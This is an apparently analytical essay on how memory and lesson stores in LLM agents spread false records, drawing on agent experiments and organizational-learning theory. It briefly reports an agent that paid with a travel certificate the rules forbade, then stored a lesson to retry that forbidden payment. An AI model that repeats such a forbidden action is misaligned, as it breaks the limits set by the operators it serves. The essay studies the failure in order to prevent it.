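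The first answer may matter less than the two Gemma runs suggest. Each run of a given model used a different question and false figure, and the five models tended to end up with stores that were mostly false on the same questions. Some false figures may have been easier to believe than others. To isolate the effect of early luck, researchers would need to repeat each question many times with different random draws.

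A final share of 99% false records is also less alarming when the store starts at 90%, because an agent that knows nothing about an invented company and sees seven records that agree and one that contradicts them has good reason to believe the seven. The runs that began with only one false record in ten are more worrying, because with Gemma 3 27B, 10 of 20 such runs still ended with mostly false records.

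A rare error can spread if the agent copies it often enough. Suppose 1% of a large store is false and the agent sees eight records each time it writes a new one. About 8% of the time, one of those eight will be false. If the agent repeats the falsehood in a quarter of those cases, about 2% of its new records will be false, so the false share of the store will rise. If it does so in only a twentieth of them, 0.4% of new records will be false and the share will fall. With eight records, the share rises when the agent repeats the falsehoods it sees more than one time in eight.

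### Real facts and larger models

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 real places and their capitals, using another real capital as the false answer. The one-in-eight rule correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. This is weaker support than it seems, because the copy probabilities came from the same runs, and the rule would also score well if nearly all the stores had moved in the same direction.

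Models were somewhat less likely to repeat a false record when they knew the correct answer. When all eight records were false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the capitals they knew least well, 41% for those they knew best, and 100% for invented facts. An agent that keeps notes on a company's private procedures is closer to the invented case, since its training is unlikely to have covered those procedures.

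More capable models did not avoid the problem. When 90% of the initial entries about invented facts were false, the store ended up mostly false in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues had predicted that this would happen in fewer than half the runs. Both models are now well behind the best available, but a better model would also be unable to recognize the true figure, because the facts were invented.

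Because nothing is deleted, the correct answer stays in the store. Chen and colleagues tested four models on stores that were 90% false, with eight attempts at each question, each using a separately drawn set of records. A single attempt was correct only 13% to 23% of the time, but at least one of the eight was correct for 63% to 75% of the questions. So a drop in an agent's score doesn't mean the store has lost the information. The agent would still need other evidence to tell which of its eight answers was right.

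### Early correction and the choice of records

In each version of another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced 15 of the agent's 150 answers with correct ones, but varied when they did so.

| Timing of the 15 corrections | Runs that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| No corrections | 47% |

These percentages come from only 15 runs each, but a larger test with 220 runs for each timing gave the same order. Much of the difference is arithmetic. Adding 15 correct records at the start lowers the false share from 9/10 to 9/25, or 36%, before the agent has written anything. If the agent first writes 135 false records, 144 of the 145 records in the store are false, and adding 15 correct records lowers the share only to 90%. Early corrections also change what the agent sees when it writes later answers.

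When the store was already mostly false, accepting only answers that agreed with each other made it worse. This rule let in more false answers and kept out the true ones, and for all five models about 99% of the stored answers ended up false.

The results also depend heavily on how the agent finds its records. Most lesson stores retrieve the entries most similar to the current task, but Chen and colleagues' agent normally drew records at random. When they retrieved by similarity instead, the share of runs that ended with mostly false records fell from 53% to 3% if 10% of the records were false at the start, and rose from 93% to 100% if 90% were. The comparison used only two models, with ten questions each.

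Similarity search made the outcome depend more on the initial records because it kept returning the same ones. In one check, it returned the same eight records at every step, so the agent never saw its own earlier answers. The search could not favour the true records because it compared records with the question, and true and false records differed only in one digit of the answer.

### From facts to lessons

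The feedback should usually be weaker for a lesson than for a fact about Baldrix Holdings. An agent applies its lessons to new tasks and often sees whether they work. A lesson can also be partly wrong and still help. New tasks also lead to different searches, so the agent is less likely to retrieve the same few entries every time.

How far errors spread depends on how strongly existing false entries increase the rate of new ones. In the majority example, raising the false share from 50% to 60% makes the next answer 21 points more likely to be false, so the error grows. For Asadolahi and colleagues' database agent, which wrote a new query each time, the effect was weaker. By their formula, a ten-point rise in the share of false successes in the store raises their share among new entries by only about four points, and even that estimate is probably too high. An effect this weak fades, and the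 store settles at a single level of error instead of moving toward all true or all false entries.

A lesson store could still behave like Chen and colleagues' store when its tasks are very similar and the feedback cannot reveal the mistake. The haversine lesson met both conditions for a while, since many map tasks involved distances or driving times and a rough estimate sometimes passed. By contrast, an agent that tries to follow the advice to use unavailable programming interfaces soon finds that it can't.

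If runs do split in this way, researchers will need many more runs to detect the split. Suppose memory makes an agent slightly better in 80% of runs and much worse in the other 20%. A researcher who did only three runs would miss the bad outcome about half the time.

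## Can organizations' remedies for scarce and misleading experience work for agents?

Levitt and March thought that organizations could reduce the problems of scarce, repetitive and confusing experience but never eliminate them. Many remedies change how people draw lessons from events. Developers can try similar changes on an agent without retraining the model, by altering its instructions or giving it more attempts at a task.

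### Getting more from one event

An organization that has had one serious accident cannot wait for several more before learning from it. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for such cases. One is to experience the event more richly, by recording more of its details and collecting several interpretations of it. The other is to simulate experience, by studying events that nearly happened or might have happened.

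Suppose a product launch fails, and the sales staff blame the price, the engineers a missing feature, and the finance department the timing. Each explanation suggests something different to look for in the records, but a firm that writes down only its managers' version will probably check only that one. Most agents similarly record only one explanation, because one model reads the trajectory once and explains it. A neutral writing instruction, like Nakayashiki's, rules out fewer explanations, and a list of failed actions, like the one Dixit and colleagues supplied, adds detail about the same event.

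*Categorizing errors in high-reliability organizations* defines a near miss as an unintended and potentially preventable departure from a standard that happens to do no harm. In hospitals, near misses are more common than harmful events and provide a warning without harming the patient, but *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* notes that they are harder to learn from. One difficulty is that a near miss supports two opposite lessons, that the danger is real and that the safeguards work.

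Agents also have near misses, but a single label for the whole episode can hide them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-Flash had a near miss each time it caught and corrected its own outdated calendar request. ReasoningBank would label such an episode a success and prompt the model to explain why it had worked. The explanation might mention the check, but the prompt doesn't include a question about what almost went wrong.

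Levitt and March thought that people could discuss hypothetical histories more openly than real events, with less political conflict. But hypothetical histories also introduce errors, because nobody knows what would really have happened. An agent can often find out by returning to the same starting point and changing one action. Reflexion's agent produced such evidence by accident when it succeeded with the mug and the lamp without following the order its lesson recommended. However, Reflexion has no step that compares a result with the lesson that preceded it.

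An agent can distinguish bad luck from a bad method simply by repeating the method. Suppose half of an agent's methods are sound and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half are flawed and succeed 20% of the time. After one failure, the chance that the method is flawed rises from 50% to 89%. If the agent then repeats the method three times and succeeds each time, that chance falls to 8%, so an agent that wrote its lesson right after the failure would have rejected a method that was probably sound.

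Repeating a task works only if the agent's luck changes from one run to the next. If a server is down all afternoon, every repeat that afternoon will fail. Repetition also won't expose a scoring program that accepts "0" but rejects "$0.00", because the program will make the same mistake each time.

March and colleagues also distinguish agreeing on what an event meant from being right about it. Members of an organization need some agreement to act together, but they can all agree on a false explanation, and March and colleagues warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither agreement nor valid knowledge. Agents agree especially easily, since copies of one model tend to explain an event in the same way. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, accepting only answers that agreed with each other made a mostly false store worse.

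### Comparing several attempts and observers

An organization can also learn from others' experience. This gives it more cases and makes it less likely to settle for a method that is only better than similar ones. But Levitt and March warn that the borrowed cases may not be independent, so organizations tend to overestimate how much evidence they have. Some of what they learn from others may be their own earlier beliefs repeated back to them. Levitt and March cite a Hans Christian Andersen tale in which a hen loses a feather and the gossip grows into news of five dead hens, which the first hen hears without recognizing the story as her own.

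In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu and colleagues tested a procedure that combines several attempts with several observers. Two different models each attempt a task twice, without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four attempts, using the task's rules and the tools' replies, and drafts one to three lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and the system stores only those that both approve. None of the models sees the correct answers.

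The procedure is meant to prevent what Zhu and colleagues call the self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error and then stores a lesson that recommends or justifies the error. In their example of the rejected payment, the agent tried to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules did not allow. It blamed the order of its steps, so it stored advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again.

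This trap is narrower than superstitious learning. If an agent makes a sound choice, fails by chance and writes a lesson against that choice, the lesson is false but doesn't endorse any error. A low rate of self-confirmation therefore doesn't show that an agent has stopped drawing false lessons from chance outcomes.

Three annotators, who did not know which method had produced each lesson, examined lessons from retail customer-service tasks that at least one run had failed. The table shows how often they found the trap. It also shows the average success of one model, MiniMax-M2.1, on tau2-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks when it used each set of lessons.

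| Source of the lessons | Lessons with the trap | Success on the same tasks | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | – | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Direct reflection on one run | 22% | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank, one run | 16% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, four runs by one model | 11% | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Three models and a unanimous vote | 5% | 86.6% | 85.1% |

Direct reflection on one run barely helped on new tasks, while the full procedure raised success by 8.7 points. Its advantage over the four-run version of ReasoningBank was smaller on two other benchmarks. It scored 58.1 overall on a set of tool-use tasks, compared with 55.7 for ReasoningBank, and completed just under 5% of web tasks, about half a point more. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons the annotators read, so the trap rates could be less precise than they look.

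Much of the gain did not depend on using different models. On the retail tasks, MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 82.2% of the time without lessons and 88.6% with lessons from the full procedure. When a single model filled all the roles, the success rate was between 86.6% and 87.1%. The vote accounted for 1.5 points. Zhu and colleagues also report that their procedure used 1.85 times as many tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, as reflection on one run, which is surprisingly few given that it runs each task four times.

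Their results allow a rough check on whether the two reviewing models made independent mistakes. People had labelled 20% of the drafted lessons as wrong. One reviewer approved 40% of these and the other approved 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 13% of the wrong lessons (0.40 × 0.32). Both actually approved 12%, so the second reviewer caught about as many of the first one's mistakes as an independent reviewer would. However, the reported percentages would fit a pool of just 125 lessons with 25 wrong ones, in which case both reviewers approved only three of the wrong lessons.

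Asadolahi and colleagues found that three models grading factual answers were less independent, because they shared many mistakes. The reviewers in *Beyond Self-Reflection* could check each lesson against written rules and the tools' output, which may have helped them more than their different training did. When the rules don't settle a question, similar models may well accept the same wrong explanation.

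The procedure can also reinforce false lessons. While it builds the store, models can use lessons from earlier tasks, and the reviewers' prompt puts those lessons in the same field as the official policy. If a false lesson gets through once, it can influence the next attempts, and the reviewers can then mistake it for a rule when they judge the lessons from those attempts.

Requiring unanimity also discards correct lessons. Of every 1,000 drafts, 800 were right and 200 were wrong. The vote kept 656 of the right lessons and 24 of the wrong ones, so it lost 144 right lessons while removing 176 wrong ones. A single reviewer would have kept 704 or 720 right lessons and 64 or 80 wrong ones, depending on the model. Some of the lost lessons were probably dispensable, because the reviewers were also told to reject anything obvious, repetitive or already in the policy.

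To test whether the remaining errors matter, Zhu and colleagues selected new retail tasks for which the agent had retrieved a lesson containing the trap. They ran the agent 60 times each with the lesson, without it and with a corrected version.

| Retrieved lesson | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

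This is better evidence of harm than the comparison between methods, because only one lesson changed. But the agent made the same error in 30% of runs without the lesson, so the lesson explains only part of the problem. The 60 runs may also include many repeats of a few tasks, in which case the results are weak evidence about other tasks.

A developer could also use the same comparison to decide whether to store a lesson. Zhu and colleagues' reviewers only read existing records and don't rerun tasks to test a draft. Such tests would take many runs. A developer would need about 170 with the lesson and another 170 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 40% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level.

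### Keeping the history as well as the lesson

If routines preserve lessons without the history behind them, an obvious remedy is to keep the history too. People could then check an old rule against the events that produced it, or draw a new rule from them. In Zollo's study of bank mergers, written tools were associated with better results, but most were checklists and manuals, which record conclusions rather than the events behind them. An agent, by contrast, can easily store its whole trajectory.

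The history may itself contain the effects of a false lesson. Wang and colleagues' *More Memory, Worse Agents* describes how an error can return after someone deletes the rule that contained it, and calls this error reproduction. Suppose the haversine lesson produces estimates close enough to succeed on several map tasks, and a developer then deletes it. The successful trajectories still contain the calculation, so a model that reads them to write new lessons may produce the same rule again. Something similar could happen in a firm that abolishes a rule but trains new staff on case files from the years when it applied.

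Wang and colleagues therefore designed an agent that stores trajectories and outcomes but no lessons. For each new task, it retrieves up to five records of similar tasks. It can then read them directly, extract useful actions from the successes, work out an overall plan from the successes, or write warnings based on the failures. It discards any guidance after the task. A separate log records which approach it used and how well that worked, so it can choose better next time.

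They used three models to compare this design with three others on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science experiments. Average success on new tasks was 59.9% for the agent with temporary guidance, 53.5% for one that stored only trajectories, 49.0% for one that stored only lessons and 49.3% for one that stored both. Temporary guidance also needed slightly fewer model calls than the others, about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 to 10.2. But the number of calls doesn't fully measure the computation used, because reading long trajectories makes each call take more computation.

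The new design, temporary guidance, scored higher than Reflexion, ExpeL and two other agents in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Both losses were with Gemma-4-31B. In ALFWorld, it reached 97.3%, compared with 98.0% for Reflexion. In ScienceWorld, it reached 54.1%, compared with 56.3% for the agent that stored both trajectories and lessons. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. One of the seven wins was also narrow, at 46.3% to 45.3% in WebShop with Llama-4-Scout.

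A more direct test kept the rest of the design the same and changed only what happened to the guidance after a task.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance did harm in all four cases, and much more with the weaker model. But the test does not show that errors reproduced themselves. Guidance written for one task may not suit another, or it may distract the agent from more useful records.

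Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction by tracing which earlier lessons were in the prompt during the runs that led to each new lesson. They flagged a lesson if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where they had retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons from runs that had a flagged lesson in the prompt were more likely to be flagged too. This could happen without any inherited error, because agents retrieve similar lessons for similar tasks, and if those tasks were hard, both the earlier and later lessons would look harmful. Wang and colleagues present the pattern only as an association.

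Discarding all guidance also means losing lessons that are reliably good. In a small test with 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without stored procedures. Correct procedures raised that rate to 40%, while incorrect ones lowered it only to 20%.

The evidence is mixed on whether checking lessons before storing them is better than discarding them all. When GPT-5.5 screened lessons for a WebShop agent that stored only lessons, the agent's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. When Wang and colleagues gave the screened lessons to the agent with temporary guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The lessons may have been correct but less useful than guidance written for the task at hand. These results come from one benchmark and one model, with no measure of variation between runs.

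Temporary guidance can also influence later tasks, since the trajectory it helped produce goes into the store. The design removes the written rule but still depends on the agent noticing errors in old records, and Xiong and colleagues' agents often copied the errors in their examples.

### Learning slowly and preserving variety

An organization can also protect itself by letting people disagree for longer. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a simulation to show how this could help. In the simulation, reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty members have random beliefs about these facts, with values of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion). The organization has a shared code of beliefs, which starts with no opinion on any of the facts.

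In each period, members learn from the code. If a member disagrees with the code about a fact, the member adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁, unless the code has no opinion. The code also learns, but only from members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these members disagree with the code about a fact, the code adopts their view with probability

1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ,

where *p*₂ is the code's learning rate and *k* is the number of better-informed members who disagree with it minus the number who agree. With *p*₂ = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the probability is 87.5%. Nobody observes reality directly, so false beliefs can spread in both directions. Eventually the members and the code agree on everything, whether or not they are right, and learning stops.

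March found that the organization's final knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly. Suppose the code is wrong about a fact and five members are right. If *p*₁ is 0.9 and the code hasn't changed after two periods, there is only a 5% chance that any of the five still holds the correct belief. If *p*₁ is 0.1, about four still do, so the code has more time to learn from them. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Until everyone agreed, the fast learners gained most from the mixture, though the slow learners contributed most to it.

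Newcomers can also supply variety. In March's simulation, they knew less on average than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the code already. Moderate turnover improved the code when members learned quickly, and turnover mattered even more when reality changed. When each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in each period, an organization without turnover learned at first, but its beliefs then declined until they were no better than chance. The code stayed moderately accurate when each member had a 10% chance of being replaced in each period.

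The simulation makes the generous assumption that the code can identify members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. Real organizations and groups of agents both need a reliable measure of performance to do this, and without one, preserving variety also preserves errors.

An agent with a memory store learns very fast by these standards, because every later session can use each new lesson. A fresh session also brings little variety, since it runs the same model with the same tendencies. March notes that turnover is much less useful when recruits already think like the organization. Using different models could supply some of this variety, and the mixed group in *Beyond Self-Reflection* beat the best single-model version by 1.5 points on retail tasks. But Zhu and colleagues did not vary how quickly agents adopted the shared lessons, so their experiment does not test March's main result.

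In *Experience Rot*, beginners coped better than experienced agents after a service had changed, which is closer to March's finding about turnover. But these beginners had no shared store where they could add what they found.

A developer could imitate turnover by having the agent run a few tasks without the memory store and saving what it discovers. If memory raises success from 76.4% to 85.1%, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests on new tasks, running one task in ten without it would lower the overall success rate by about 0.9 points. The developer could also compare the runs with and without memory to see whether the lessons were still helping.

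Wang and colleagues' agent already does some deliberate exploration, but only when choosing how to use its records. It scores each of its four approaches by adding a bonus to that approach's average reward on similar past tasks. The bonus is 0.5 × √(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the number of past attempts it consults and *n* is the number that used that approach. With ten attempts, an approach used twice gets a bonus of 0.54 and one used eight times gets 0.27. After an initial period, the agent also picks an approach at random a tenth of the time. This keeps it from abandoning an approach after one bad result, as happens in the hot stove effect.

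An experiment with the same agent is a weak test of learning speed. The agent can multiply the weight of old results by a fixed factor each time a new result arrives, so a lower factor makes it respond faster to recent results. With Qwen3-Coder-Next in ALFWorld, the success rate was 90.0% with a factor of 0.98, 87.3% with 0.99, 96.0% with 0.998 and 88.7% when old results kept their full weight. The agent did best when it learned fairly slowly, but the scores rise and fall without a clear trend. The factor also affects the choice of approach only, so the test cannot show how fast an agent should adopt a lesson.

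Levitt and March recommend patience because frequent changes alter a situation before anyone has understood it. ReasoningBank can add up to three items after every episode, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped or hurt. An agent could wait for more evidence before writing anything. The better tool in Nakayashiki's printed example fails about once in six runs. If its failures are independent, it fails twice in a row in only about one of every 40 pairs of runs. Waiting for two failures in a row would therefore prevent most false alarms, but an agent would need one more failure to notice that a tool had really broken. Waiting is also harmful when a store already contains false records, since Chen and colleagues found that early corrections prevented more errors than late ones.
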